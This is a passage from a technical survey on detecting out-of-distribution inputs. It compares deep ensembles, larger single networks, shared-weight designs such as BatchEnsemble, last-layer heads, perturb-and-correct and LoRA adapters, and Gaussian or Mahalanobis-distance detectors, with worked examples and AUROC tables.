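A change of scale alone can produce such a fall. Suppose familiar and novel scores follow exponential distributions with means of 1 and 3 in a large ensemble, and every score is half as big in a small one. Both ensembles rank the inputs identically, with an AUROC of 0.75. But between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the large ensemble's familiar scores, the ratio of the novel share to the familiar share is about 17 for the small ensemble and 2.8 for the large one.

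Measures that don't depend on a fixed band give better evidence. Gillis and colleagues also tested their own score, based on the gap between the two highest averaged probabilities relative to how much the heads vary on them. Its AUROC fell from 0.941 with five heads to about 0.92 with 100, and its FPR@95 rose from 17.3% with five heads to 23.8% with ten. Pairwise divergence had an AUROC of 0.891 with 100 heads, lower than the other scores, which Gillis and colleagues attribute to its lack of an upper limit.

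The ranking got worse, but the experiment doesn't show that averaging more heads caused it. The theorem compares an average over 100 heads with an average over 99 of the same heads, but Gillis and colleagues trained a new network for each number of heads, and the heads changed. On familiar images, the variance among the heads' probabilities more than tripled between 5 and 100 heads. Small-sample bias could explain an increase of at most about a quarter. Accuracy stayed at about 95% throughout, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the decline in ranking.

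Detection didn't get worse with more predictions in a variant that used dropout to vary them. The AUROC of the margin score stayed at 0.934 from 5 predictions to 100, and that of a bounded version of pairwise divergence rose slightly, from 0.911 to 0.916. A large number of predictions is therefore not harmful in itself. The study tested separately trained networks only at M = 5, so it can't show what happens to a deep ensemble with 100 members.

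### A fourth expert

Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) report in *MARVEL* that detection declines after only three members. Their system classifies medical images and flags unfamiliar ones. They designed it for data in which some diseases are rare, and in their training sets the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest.

The members, called experts, are classifiers on one shared network. A setting τ controls how strongly each expert's training favours rare classes. A value of 0 does not correct for class imbalance, 1 compensates for it, and 2 overcompensates. The detector averages the experts' probabilities for an extra "outlier" class, then averages the result with the output of a separate classifier trained only to tell medical images from everyday photographs.

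| AUROC, approximate | One expert | Three experts | Change with a fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.02 |
| Skin lesions | 0.80 | 0.88 | −0.05 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.89 | 0.92 | −0.04 |

On colorectal tissue, adding a fourth expert worsened detection by more than the second and third had improved it. On skin lesions, it reversed more than half of their gain. These losses are several times larger than the gains from doubling an ordinary deep ensemble from five networks to ten.

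They don't contradict the theorem, because the system violates the theorem's conditions in three ways. AUROC is not a convex loss. The experts are not exchangeable, because each has its own value of τ and the order in which they join matters. Finally, Anudeep and Sundaresan train the experts together by minimising the sum of their losses, so adding a fourth expert changes the shared network and therefore the other three experts.

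Jointly trained members can still be exchangeable, as identical heads with random starting weights are. But joint training breaks the comparison between system sizes, because the first three members of a four-member system are no longer the members of the three-member system.

Mattei and Garreau point out that shuffling any fixed set of models makes it exchangeable, however different the models are. So for four finished experts, the average of all four has a log loss no higher than the expected log loss of averaging three picked at random. The best three may still have a lower loss than all four. When some models are known to be much better than others, they recommend a weighted average.

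### Telling one decline from another

If measured detection performance falls as networks are added, the cause may be noise around a plateau, a threshold that stayed fixed while the scale of the scores changed, individual networks that got worse, or a real decline in how well the scores rank inputs. These causes have different remedies, so a developer should identify the cause before removing networks.

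When a drop is small and the curve has already flattened, noise is the most likely explanation. For example, the ordinary ensemble of Wang and colleagues did slightly worse on house numbers with 20 networks than with 15. Resampling from one pool of networks would show whether such a drop persists.

Rescaling the scores doesn't change AUROC, but it does change how many inputs a fixed threshold flags. The usual scores shift somewhat by construction as networks are added. Because entropy is concave, the theorem for convex functions applies in reverse, so the expected entropy of the averaged prediction never falls when an exchangeable member is added. This holds for both familiar and novel photographs.

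Suppose two members give a familiar cat probabilities of 0.95 and 0.75, with dog as the only alternative. Their entropies are 0.199 and 0.562, and the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.423. At a threshold of 0.4, the first member alone would accept the photograph, but the ensemble flags it. The same upward drift in entropy also causes calibration error to grow in large ensembles. Resetting the threshold on familiar data for each ensemble size M compensates for the drift. An average of the members' scores, such as average energy, has the same expected value at every size.

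A developer can test each member alone to see whether the members have got worse. If the new members score lower than the old ones, the problem is their quality rather than the number of members. This may happen when a system gives each added expert a more extreme job. When members share a network, the old ones need retesting too, since training with more heads or experts may have changed them.

If AUROC still declines with M when the members are equally good and the sample of networks is large, ranking quality is really falling. Averaging is then reinforcing wrong rankings that most members share. A different score or more varied members may help, but more members of the same kind would not. The decline that Gillis and colleagues measured may not be an example, because changes in the members could explain it. The slight fall that Fathullah and Gales measured on house numbers with separately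 trained networks could be real, but without error bars it could just as well be noise.

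## Can one larger network, or several heads on a shared one, replace an ensemble?

An ensemble of four networks uses four times as much computation as one of its members, so it should outperform that member. Comparing it with one larger network is a harder test. On photographs of known classes, including unusual photographs, a larger network can closely match an ensemble. Few experiments have tested this on novel classes.

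A developer can also reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs by having its members share most of their weights. Some ensembles of this kind detect novel images no better than one network does, but one design from 2026 did slightly better than five separate networks.

### Four small networks against one wide network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement gives an ensemble anything that a single network lacks. Instead of entropy, they used a quadratic measure of uncertainty:

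U(p) = 1 − Σ p(c)², summed over the classes

It is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction P splits exactly into two parts:

U(P) = variance among the members + average of U(pₘ)

The variance here is calculated across the members' probabilities for each class, then summed over the classes. Suppose one member gives cat a probability of 0.9 and dog 0.1, and another gives cat 0.1 and dog 0.9. Each member's prediction has an uncertainty of 0.18. Their average gives each class a probability of 0.5 and has an uncertainty of 0.5. The difference of 0.32 is the variance.

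If disagreement adds information about unfamiliar photographs, members should disagree more on them than on familiar photographs that leave the individual networks equally unsure. Abe and colleagues tested this with ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members' predictions varied more on shifted photographs. But among photographs with the same average member uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant. Variance was higher on the shifted sets because they contained more photographs that left the individual networks unsure, and that uncertainty can also be measured with a single network.

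The shifted sets contained newly collected photographs of the same classes, photographs of those classes from another source, and artificially blurred or fogged copies. None included a class the networks hadn't learned, so the result concerns shift rather than OOD detection. Xia and Bouganis later found much the same pattern with novel classes, with a small exception for textures.

Variance measures how much averaging the members' predictions improves the *Brier score*, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true label and 0 for the others). The ensemble's score is lower than the members' average score by exactly the variance, whatever the true label is. If the photograph in the example shows a cat, the two members score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The ensemble scores 0.50, and the difference is again 0.32.

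Abe and colleagues then tested whether a larger network improves predictions on the same photographs as an ensemble does. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, whose layers are four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network each had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of its test set. Across photographs, their improvements over one ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

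Some of that correlation would appear with any better model, because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18 and any better model gains most where that network was badly wrong. Control comparisons address most of this concern. Two ensembles with matching performance, or two single networks with matching performance, were no more similar to each other than the ensemble was to the wide network.

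Making every layer four times as wide multiplies the number of weights in most weight matrices by 16, so the wide network would have about four times as many weights as the whole ensemble. The experiment matched the two on performance, not on the computing resources they need. Abe and colleagues do cite earlier work in which single networks and ensembles with similar numbers of weights performed similarly.

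They also compared accuracy on familiar and shifted images for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, single networks lay close to a straight line, so accuracy on familiar images predicted accuracy on shifted ones. Ensembles lay on nearly the same line, even when they combined different architectures, so an ensemble was about as accurate on shifted images as a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images.

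Abe and colleagues found no reason, practical considerations aside, to prefer an ensemble to a well-chosen single network. They still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a given network, because training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward.

### A proof for a simpler model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a similar equivalence for *random-feature regression*, a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The model computes d fixed random functions of the input, such as max(0, ω·x) for a random vector ω, and learns only how to weight them, much like a network that trains only its last layer. When d is larger than n, the number of training examples, many weightings fit every example exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest of them. The members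 of an ensemble differ only in their random functions.

Each member's prediction equals the prediction of a model with infinitely many features plus an error that averages to zero. The average of infinitely many members therefore equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model at every input. The proof requires only mild conditions, mainly that extreme feature values are rare. If training also includes a small penalty on large weights, the two predictions differ by an amount at most proportional to the penalty.

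The variance among the members is then the average squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model, so it measures how much a prediction would change if the model had unlimited capacity.

With Gaussian features, one member's variance at input x is A(x)/(d − n − 1), where d is the number of features, n is the number of training examples, and A(x) doesn't depend on d. With 12 training examples, averaging four members with 200 features each gives a variance of A(x)/748, while one model with all 800 features has a variance of A(x)/787, which is 5% lower. With 20 features per member, the variance is A(x)/28 for the ensemble and A(x)/67 for the single model. For the same total number of features, the single model therefore has much lower variance when the members have barely enough features to fit the data, but only slightly lower variance when they have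 many more than they need.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for models whose penalty on large weights has been tuned. For a fixed total number of features, a single model has the lowest expected error, but an ensemble comes close if each of its models has more features than there are training examples.

The Gaussian case also supports using disagreement to detect novel inputs, because A(x) is then proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the training data. Dern and colleagues found that variance followed a substantially different pattern across inputs when the function was max(0, ω·x). Disagreement may still be higher on novel inputs in that case, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

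Unlike this model, deep networks learn their features instead of drawing them at random. Dern and colleagues also tested some trained networks on house-price data and found that ensembles had about the same error as larger single networks with the same total number of weights. This supports the theory outside its assumptions, but only for small networks and a regression task.

A single model can match an ensemble's predictions without matching its ability to detect errors and novel inputs. A single regression model outputs one number with no measure of uncertainty, whereas an ensemble also provides the variance of its members' predictions. A single classifier outputs probabilities, so its entropy can replace the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, but it can't provide mutual information, which requires several predictions.

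### Disagreement hidden by averaging

Suppose a developer divides 24 networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and treats the averages as members of a new ensemble. If the networks' probabilities for "cat" have variance v, the averages over groups of g networks have variance v/g. The averages of larger groups therefore differ less from each other, although the individual networks disagree as much as before.

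Kirsch (2025), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. (The architecture is Wide-ResNet-28-1 in the text but ResNet-50 in a figure caption.) As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers shrank towards zero, and its AUROC fell slowly from around 0.985 towards 0.97.

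The lower AUROC more likely comes from having fewer groups than from the shrinking disagreement, which is Kirsch's explanation. Dividing every photograph's variance by the same g doesn't change the ranking. Suppose again that the probabilities are normally distributed and their true variance is twice as large for an airplane as for a cat. The measured variance will be larger for the cat about 5% of the time with 24 separate networks, but 39% of the time with two groups. A detector can avoid this by using the entropy of the overall average, which is the same for every grouping.

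Kirsch suggests that a wide network may average many internal sub-networks in a similar way, so that the members of an ensemble of wide networks disagree less. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks to read handwritten digits and used pictures of clothing as the novel inputs. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest were 128 times as wide.

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
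|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

As the networks got wider, they disagreed less, but detection improved slightly. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement, fell by a factor of four on digits but only two on clothing, so the ratio of clothing to digits roughly doubled even though the difference narrowed. A fixed threshold would flag fewer images in the wider ensembles, but the ranking was no worse. The result may not hold for harder images, since Kirsch cites earlier work in which a similar change made detection much worse for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

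The experiment also allows a rare direct comparison between one larger network and an ensemble at detecting a novel class of image. The weight counts below are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Detector, scored by entropy | Total weights | AUROC on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| One network of width 4 | 0.24 million | 0.838 |
| Ten networks of width 1 | 0.53 million | 0.833 |
| Ten networks of width 4 | 2.4 million | 0.845 |
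| One network of width 64 | 11.6 million | 0.843 |

One network of width 4 did better than ten of width 1, even though the ten have more than twice as many weights in total. But ten networks of width 4 did better than a single network of width 64, which has about five times as many weights as the ten combined. The differences are 0.005 and 0.002 and are reported without error bars, so neither approach has a clear advantage here.

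Kirsch also tried to recover hidden disagreement by extracting ten sub-networks from one network of width 64. On clothing, the sub-networks disagreed about three quarters as much as ten separately trained networks of that width. But this did not improve detection, as the entropy of their averaged predictions had an AUROC of 0.838, slightly below the original network's 0.843.

### Do very wide networks become identical?

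Kirsch also argues that disagreement should vanish in infinitely wide networks. The argument draws on *neural tangent kernel* theory, which describes how such networks learn by gradient descent. Kirsch claims that networks of the same design converge to the same function regardless of their random starting weights, but this is not true in general.

For squared error, the theory gives the trained network's prediction for an input x as

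f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Here f₀ is the function the network computes before training, X is the set of training inputs, and y is their correct answers. K contains the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, and k(x) contains those between x and each training input. The kernel values are the same for every random start, but f₀ varies.

At a training input, the formula gives exactly the correct answer, so all the networks agree. At an input unlike any of the training data, k(x) is close to zero and each network keeps something close to its own random f₀(x). Suppose there is one training example x₁, with a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.2 with x. The prediction is then

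f(x) = 0.2y + f₀(x) − 0.2f₀(x₁)

The first term is the same for every network, but the other two depend on the network's random initial weights. The predictions of infinitely wide networks can therefore agree on familiar inputs and differ on novel ones, as an ensemble's should.

The networks do become identical if they all output zero before training. The model that Dern and colleagues studied meets this condition because its trainable weights start at zero. Ruben and colleagues likewise find that members become identical when each has infinitely many random features. A developer who wants very wide networks to disagree should therefore not start them all with zero output.

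Kirsch's measurements are also more consistent with disagreement levelling off as networks widen than with it vanishing. Mutual information on clothing was 0.110 at width 32, 0.114 at width 64 and 0.110 at width 128. The comparison is only suggestive, because these networks had finite width and used a different loss from the one in the formula.

Larger members can still make an ensemble worse. In 2021 experiments on networks already much larger than they needed to be to fit their training data, enlarging them further worsened the ensemble's test loss, calibration and common measures of OOD detection. Longer training had the same effect, which suggests stopping training early could help. Kirsch's digit networks showed a slight improvement instead, so a developer should measure detection before enlarging every member.

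### Ensembles that share most of one network

Designs that need less computation than a deep ensemble differ in how much their members share. *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2019) proposed the *deep sub-ensemble*, whose members share their lower layers. The developer trains one network, freezes its lower layers and trains further copies of the upper layers on top of them. Each image then passes through the shared layers only once. Compared with a deep ensemble, this reduced the computation needed for predictions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and by a factor of 5 to 15 for another network on images of house numbers.

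In BatchEnsemble, all members share one weight matrix W in each layer. Each member also has two short lists of learned numbers per layer, r and s, and multiplies the weight in row i and column j by r(i)s(j). For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240, only 1.6% more than a single network. This mainly saves storage, because each member still applies the shared weights to its own activations, though a processor can handle all the members in one batch.

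A *last-layer ensemble* freezes everything except the final layer and trains several heads on the same features. This takes little more computation than one network, but the heads tend to end up alike. Training a linear head on fixed features is a convex problem, so different random starts lead towards essentially the same solution. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, try to make the heads differ. Each head first computes a short list of activations, and training penalizes correlation between the activations of different heads.

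*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds ensemble members from a trained network without retraining it. The method randomly changes the weights of one hidden layer, then refits the next layer to keep its outputs on a sample of training images as close as possible to the original ones. Each random change gives a new member. The members agree on images like those in the sample, but they can disagree on novel images, where the correction may fail.

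*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) tested BatchEnsemble. The other three designs were tested by the researchers who proposed them. The studies use different networks and scores, so the AUROCs below are comparable only within a row.

| Design | Training data | Novel images | One network | Shared design | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-ensemble, 15 members | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.655 and 0.787 | 0.973 | 0.996 |
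| BatchEnsemble | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.893 | 0.888 | 0.924 |
| Covariance heads, 10 members | Five CIFAR-10 classes | House numbers | 0.723 | 0.605 | 0.672 |
| Perturb-and-correct | CIFAR-10 | Four dissimilar sets | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.946 |

The sub-ensemble achieved most of the deep ensemble's gain, but the experiment's starting point is noisy. With one member, each is just an ordinary network, so their AUROCs of 0.655 and 0.787 should differ only by chance. With 15 members, the sub-ensemble still ranked 2.7% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.4% for the deep ensemble. Over ten runs, Valdenegro-Toro also found that the sub-ensemble's error closely followed that of the first network, whose frozen layers all the members use.

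BatchEnsemble performed like a single network. Its members' average disagreement on house numbers, measured by mutual information, was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members had almost parallel weight vectors and hardly ever chose different labels. The networks trained for 75 passes through the training data, whereas the original BatchEnsemble experiments trained wider networks for 250 to 375. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that this explains the better results in the original work. Longer training might produce more variety, but they didn't test it.

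The covariance penalty made the heads disagree more but did not improve detection. On familiar images, it raised the variance among ten heads to about 170 times that of heads with a simpler penalty on their weights, or 42% of the deep ensemble's variance. It also improved calibration. But its AUROC was lower than that of the simpler heads on both house numbers and the five CIFAR-10 classes missing from training. The figures in the table are low partly because mutual information was used as the detection score. With that score, even the deep ensemble did worse on house numbers than one network did with maximum probability.

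The penalty worked better on the features of a stronger network. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues trained 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18 and tested them on five sets of novel images, two similar to CIFAR-10 and three dissimilar.

| AUROC | Similar sets | Dissimilar sets |
|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary heads, mutual information | 0.812 | 0.858 |
| 32 heads with covariance penalty, mutual information | 0.858 | 0.912 |
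| Original network, maximum probability | 0.859 | 0.909 |
| Original network, distance to nearest training features | 0.887 | 0.934 |

The penalty made the heads much better detectors, but they only matched the maximum probability of the network that supplied their features. The distance from an image's features to those of training images worked better than either and needed no extra heads, though it requires storing the training features. The advantage of last-layer ensembles here is in calibration rather than detection.

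The evidence for replacing a deep ensemble is strongest for perturb-and-correct. It beat an ensemble of five separate networks by a small margin on the dissimilar images in the table. On images similar to CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.916 compared with the ensemble's 0.911, and its FPR@95 was 33% compared with 40%. Quint repeated the test with three separately trained starting networks, and the differences on similar images were larger than the variation between those starting networks.

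The method needs the correction because random changes to one network are not enough by themselves, as Fang and colleagues had found. When Quint left out the correction on ImageNet, average AUROC on dissimilar images fell from 0.879 to 0.844, below the 0.860 for maximum probability with the original network. Mahalanobis distance did better than the corrected ensemble, at 0.926. The experiment did not include a deep ensemble, so it is unknown whether the method can replace one on ImageNet.

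Quint's method saves training time. The starting network for CIFAR-10 took 8,010 seconds to train, and constructing the other members took at most about 100 seconds more. Training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. With the same number of members, the two methods take about the same time to process an image, at 7.5 and 7.3 milliseconds.

Perturb-and-correct is less useful for reducing errors. Its members give nearly the same outputs as the original network on familiar images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, slightly below the original's. The deep ensemble reached 96.6%, so it left fewer errors to detect. Perturb-and-correct can also fail to detect shifted inputs when the correction works as well on them as on familiar ones. In one set of experiments with simulated robots, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for three robots but 0.343 for a humanoid, where shifted inputs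 usually received lower uncertainty than familiar ones.

### Adapters on one language model

Training several large language models just to combine them usually takes too much compute. Training several *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, on a single pretrained model takes less. The common low-rank type, LoRA, keeps each chosen weight matrix W fixed and uses W + BA in its place, where B and A are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 weights to about 16.8 million, or 0.4%, so ten adapters would add 4%. Running them increases computation by a larger proportion, because each adapter changes the activations inside the model, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through most of it.

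Adapters on one model are less independent than separately trained models because they share everything the model learned in pretraining, including its mistakes. If the pretrained model represents a novel kind of text as though it were familiar, the adapters' small changes may leave that representation largely intact in every member. The members' errors are then highly correlated, and averaging can't remove the part they share.

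The usual way of initialising adapters removes another source of variety. B starts at zero, so every adapted model initially makes the same predictions as the pretrained one, and f₀ in the neural tangent kernel formula is the same for every member. The members can still diverge because A starts with random values and the order of the training examples varies, but they lack the random starting functions that help separately initialised networks disagree on novel inputs. Adding a new output layer with random weights restores some of that variety.

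Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained model can still disagree enough to detect novel images, as four fine-tuned copies of one vision transformer did in tests by Turkoglu and colleagues. However, fine-tuning can change every weight in a copy, so those members could change in more ways than members that use low-rank adapters.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues gave the heads less freedom by placing 32 of them on a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model. The heads sorted messages from five internet discussion groups by topic. The novel inputs were messages from five related groups and messages with their words shuffled. On shuffled messages, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.825 with ordinary heads and 0.881 when a penalty kept the heads' weights different. Replacing this penalty with the covariance penalty made no clear difference on shuffled messages and lowered AUROC on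 the related groups from 0.773 to 0.752.

These heads all use the same fixed features, whereas adapters can change the features, so adapters may produce more useful disagreement. A developer could test whether an adapter ensemble is worth using by comparing it, on the same novel texts, with a single adapter that has as many weights in total. Adding an ensemble of separately pretrained models to the test would show how much sharing one model weakens detection.

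## How do Gaussian components over a network's features detect novel inputs?

A Gaussian mixture flags inputs whose features fall in regions with little training data. It can compete with detectors that combine several predictions, as Mahalanobis distance did in Quint's ImageNet test.

### From training photographs to a density

The developer runs the training photographs through the trained network, stores their features and fits the mixture to those features. For a new photograph, the detector computes the features h and flags the photograph if −ln q(h) exceeds a threshold. The developer can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of familiar photographs held back from training pass.

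Suppose the network has a single feature, and the training photographs form two equal clusters centred at −4 and +4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Across all the photographs, the feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 17. The spread within each cluster contributes 1 to this variance, and the squared distance between each cluster's centre and the mean contributes 16.

| Feature value | Density, one Gaussian | Density, two Gaussians |
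|---|---|---|
| 0, the empty midpoint | 0.097 | 0.0001 |
| +4, a cluster centre | 0.060 | 0.20 |

As in the earlier example of long-haired and short-haired cats, the single Gaussian gives the midpoint a higher density than the cluster centre, so no threshold can flag the midpoint and accept the centre. With two Gaussians, the density is about 1,500 times higher at the centre than at the midpoint.

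### One Gaussian per class

If each class forms one cluster, the labels determine which Gaussian each training photograph belongs to, and fitting takes only averages. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built the detector that later Mahalanobis methods modify. For n training photographs, of which n(c) belong to class c, the means and the shared covariance are

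μ(c) = (1/n(c)) Σ h, summed over the photographs in class c

S = (1/n) Σ (h − μ(c))(h − μ(c))ᵀ, summed over all photographs, each with its own class mean

Sharing one covariance matrix across classes provides enough data to estimate one that can be inverted. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048 features. A covariance matrix estimated from a single class would therefore have no inverse, and the Mahalanobis distance would be undefined.

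The detection score is min D(c)², the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance from h to any class mean, with S as the covariance.

This is nearly the same as the mixture's own score. With equal weights, −ln q(h) equals −ln Σ exp(−D(c)²/2) plus a constant. The nearest class contributes the largest term in the sum, and the whole sum is at most C times that term, so

½ min D(c)² − ln C ≤ −ln Σ exp(−D(c)²/2) ≤ ½ min D(c)²

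For ten classes, the gap is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. If a network has 512 features and they are Gaussian, ½D² from a photograph's own class mean averages 256 with a standard deviation of 16, so a gap of 2.3 rarely matters. Morteza and Li (2021) give this bound in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* and compare the two scores on networks trained on CIFAR-100. Both scores had an average AUROC of 0.827 over six sets of novel images.

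Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian features. Expanding the squared distance gives

−½D(c)² = −½hᵀS⁻¹h + μ(c)ᵀS⁻¹h − ½μ(c)ᵀS⁻¹μ(c)

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The rest is a linear function of h, which is what a network's final layer computes. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Other feature distributions lead to the same classifier, so a softmax classifier doesn't imply Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

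The cancelled term helps detect novel inputs because it changes as features move far out in any direction. A network can learn logits that contain only the linear part. Its label probabilities would still be correct, but its energy score would not follow the density of the training data, as Morteza and Li show.

In 2018, Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. Their best results required more than distance alone.

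| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.899 | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.939 | 45.5% |
| The same, with adjusted pixels | 0.983 | 7.7% |
| Distances from several layers | 0.984 | 8.6% |
| Several layers and adjusted pixels | 0.991 | 3.6% |

The pixel adjustment changes each image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class. The multi-layer version fits separate Gaussians at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum of the distances.

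For the figures in the table, the settings of both additions were tuned on images from the same novel set used for testing. Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector without novel images, using familiar images altered to fool the network. FPR@95 on house numbers then rose from 3.6% to 24.2%. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.844. A developer who doesn't know what kind of novel input to expect should plan for the weaker results.

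### Expectation-maximisation

When one class contains several clusters, such as long-haired and short-haired cats, the class labels don't identify which cluster each example belongs to. The components are then usually fitted with *expectation-maximisation*, which starts from a guess and alternates between two steps.

The expectation step calculates how much of each training photograph to assign to each Gaussian. For photograph i and Gaussian k, this share is

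rᵢₖ = wₖ N(hᵢ; μₖ, Sₖ) / Σ wⱼ N(hᵢ; μⱼ, Sⱼ), with the sum over all the Gaussians j

The maximisation step treats the shares as fractional memberships and recalculates each Gaussian from them:

wₖ = (1/n) Σ rᵢₖ

μₖ = Σ rᵢₖ hᵢ / Σ rᵢₖ

Sₖ = Σ rᵢₖ (hᵢ − μₖ)(hᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ / Σ rᵢₖ

where each sum runs over the training photographs. The algorithm repeats both steps until the values stop changing.

For the clusters at −4 and +4, suppose the guess is two equally weighted Gaussians at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 2. The expectation step assigns 88% of a photograph at +4 to the right-hand Gaussian and 12% to the left-hand one. With a large training set, the first three maximisation steps move the means to ±3.08, ±3.68 and ±3.99.

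A round never lowers the likelihood of the training features, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution. If both Gaussians start at 0 with the same spread, the algorithm splits every photograph evenly between them. Both then stay at 0 with a variance of 17, and the mixture is no better than a single Gaussian. Developers therefore often try several random starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

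### A guarantee for Gaussian data

Morteza and Li prove that the mixture score ranks inputs exactly by the density of familiar data if all classes are equally common and each is Gaussian with the same covariance.

Their main theorem adds the assumption that novel inputs also follow a Gaussian with that covariance, centred at some other point. It concerns the average of Σ exp(−D(c)²/2), which is high for familiar inputs. Let α(c) be half the Mahalanobis distance between the novel centre and the mean of class c. The average over novel inputs is at most

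Σ [probability that a novel input lies at least α(c) from its own centre + exp(−α(c)²/2)], summed over the classes

A novel input within α(c) of its own centre is at least α(c) from the class mean, so its term is at most exp(−α(c)²/2). The term for any other novel input is at most 1. As the novel centre moves away from every class, the resulting bound on the average for novel inputs falls to zero, while the average for familiar inputs stays the same. A second bound shows that the difference between the two averages shrinks to zero as the novel centre approaches the class means.

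The first bound is informative with few features. With one feature, one class and a novel centre six standard deviations away, it limits the novel average to 0.014, compared with a familiar average of 0.707. With 512 features, however, a typical novel input lies about 22.6 standard deviations from its own centre. Nearly every novel input is then further than α = 3 from its centre, so at the same separation of six the bound is about 1, which the term can never exceed anyway. The theorem concerns averages of an exponential score, so it doesn't guarantee any particular AUROC or FPR@95.

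Morteza and Li also found in simulations that detection is harder in high dimensions. FPR@95 rose as they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,000 while keeping the distance between the class means and the novel centre fixed at 10.

### Too many uninformative directions

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, including those in which novel inputs look ordinary, so it can obscure a large difference in one direction. Suppose a class has 500 independent features, and novel inputs differ from it by five standard deviations in one of them. The squared distance averages 500 for familiar inputs, with a standard deviation of 32, and 525 for novel ones. The resulting AUROC is only about 0.71, whereas using the one informative feature alone would give more than 0.999.

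Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-10 images as novel inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-100. They found that the novel images stood out in the 120 directions where the features varied most. In the remaining directions, familiar and novel images had similar distances, and these distances made up much of the total distance.

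Their *relative Mahalanobis distance* subtracts a second distance:

relative score for class c = D(c)² − D₀²

Here D₀ is the distance from one Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class. The detector again takes the smallest score over the classes. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two distances are almost equal and cancel, so an input that is unusual only in those directions becomes harder to detect.

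| AUROC | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 network, CIFAR-10 images | 0.749 | 0.810 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 images | 0.885 | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Bacterial DNA, unseen classes | 0.531 | 0.690 | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer, CIFAR-10 images | 0.944 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

In the first three tests, the correction made a poor detector slightly better than maximum probability. It didn't help the vision transformer, which was pretrained on a much larger set of images before Ren and colleagues fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

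More training can also make the ordinary distance worse at detecting novel inputs. On the DNA task, its AUROC reached 0.662 early in training and then fell to 0.531, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

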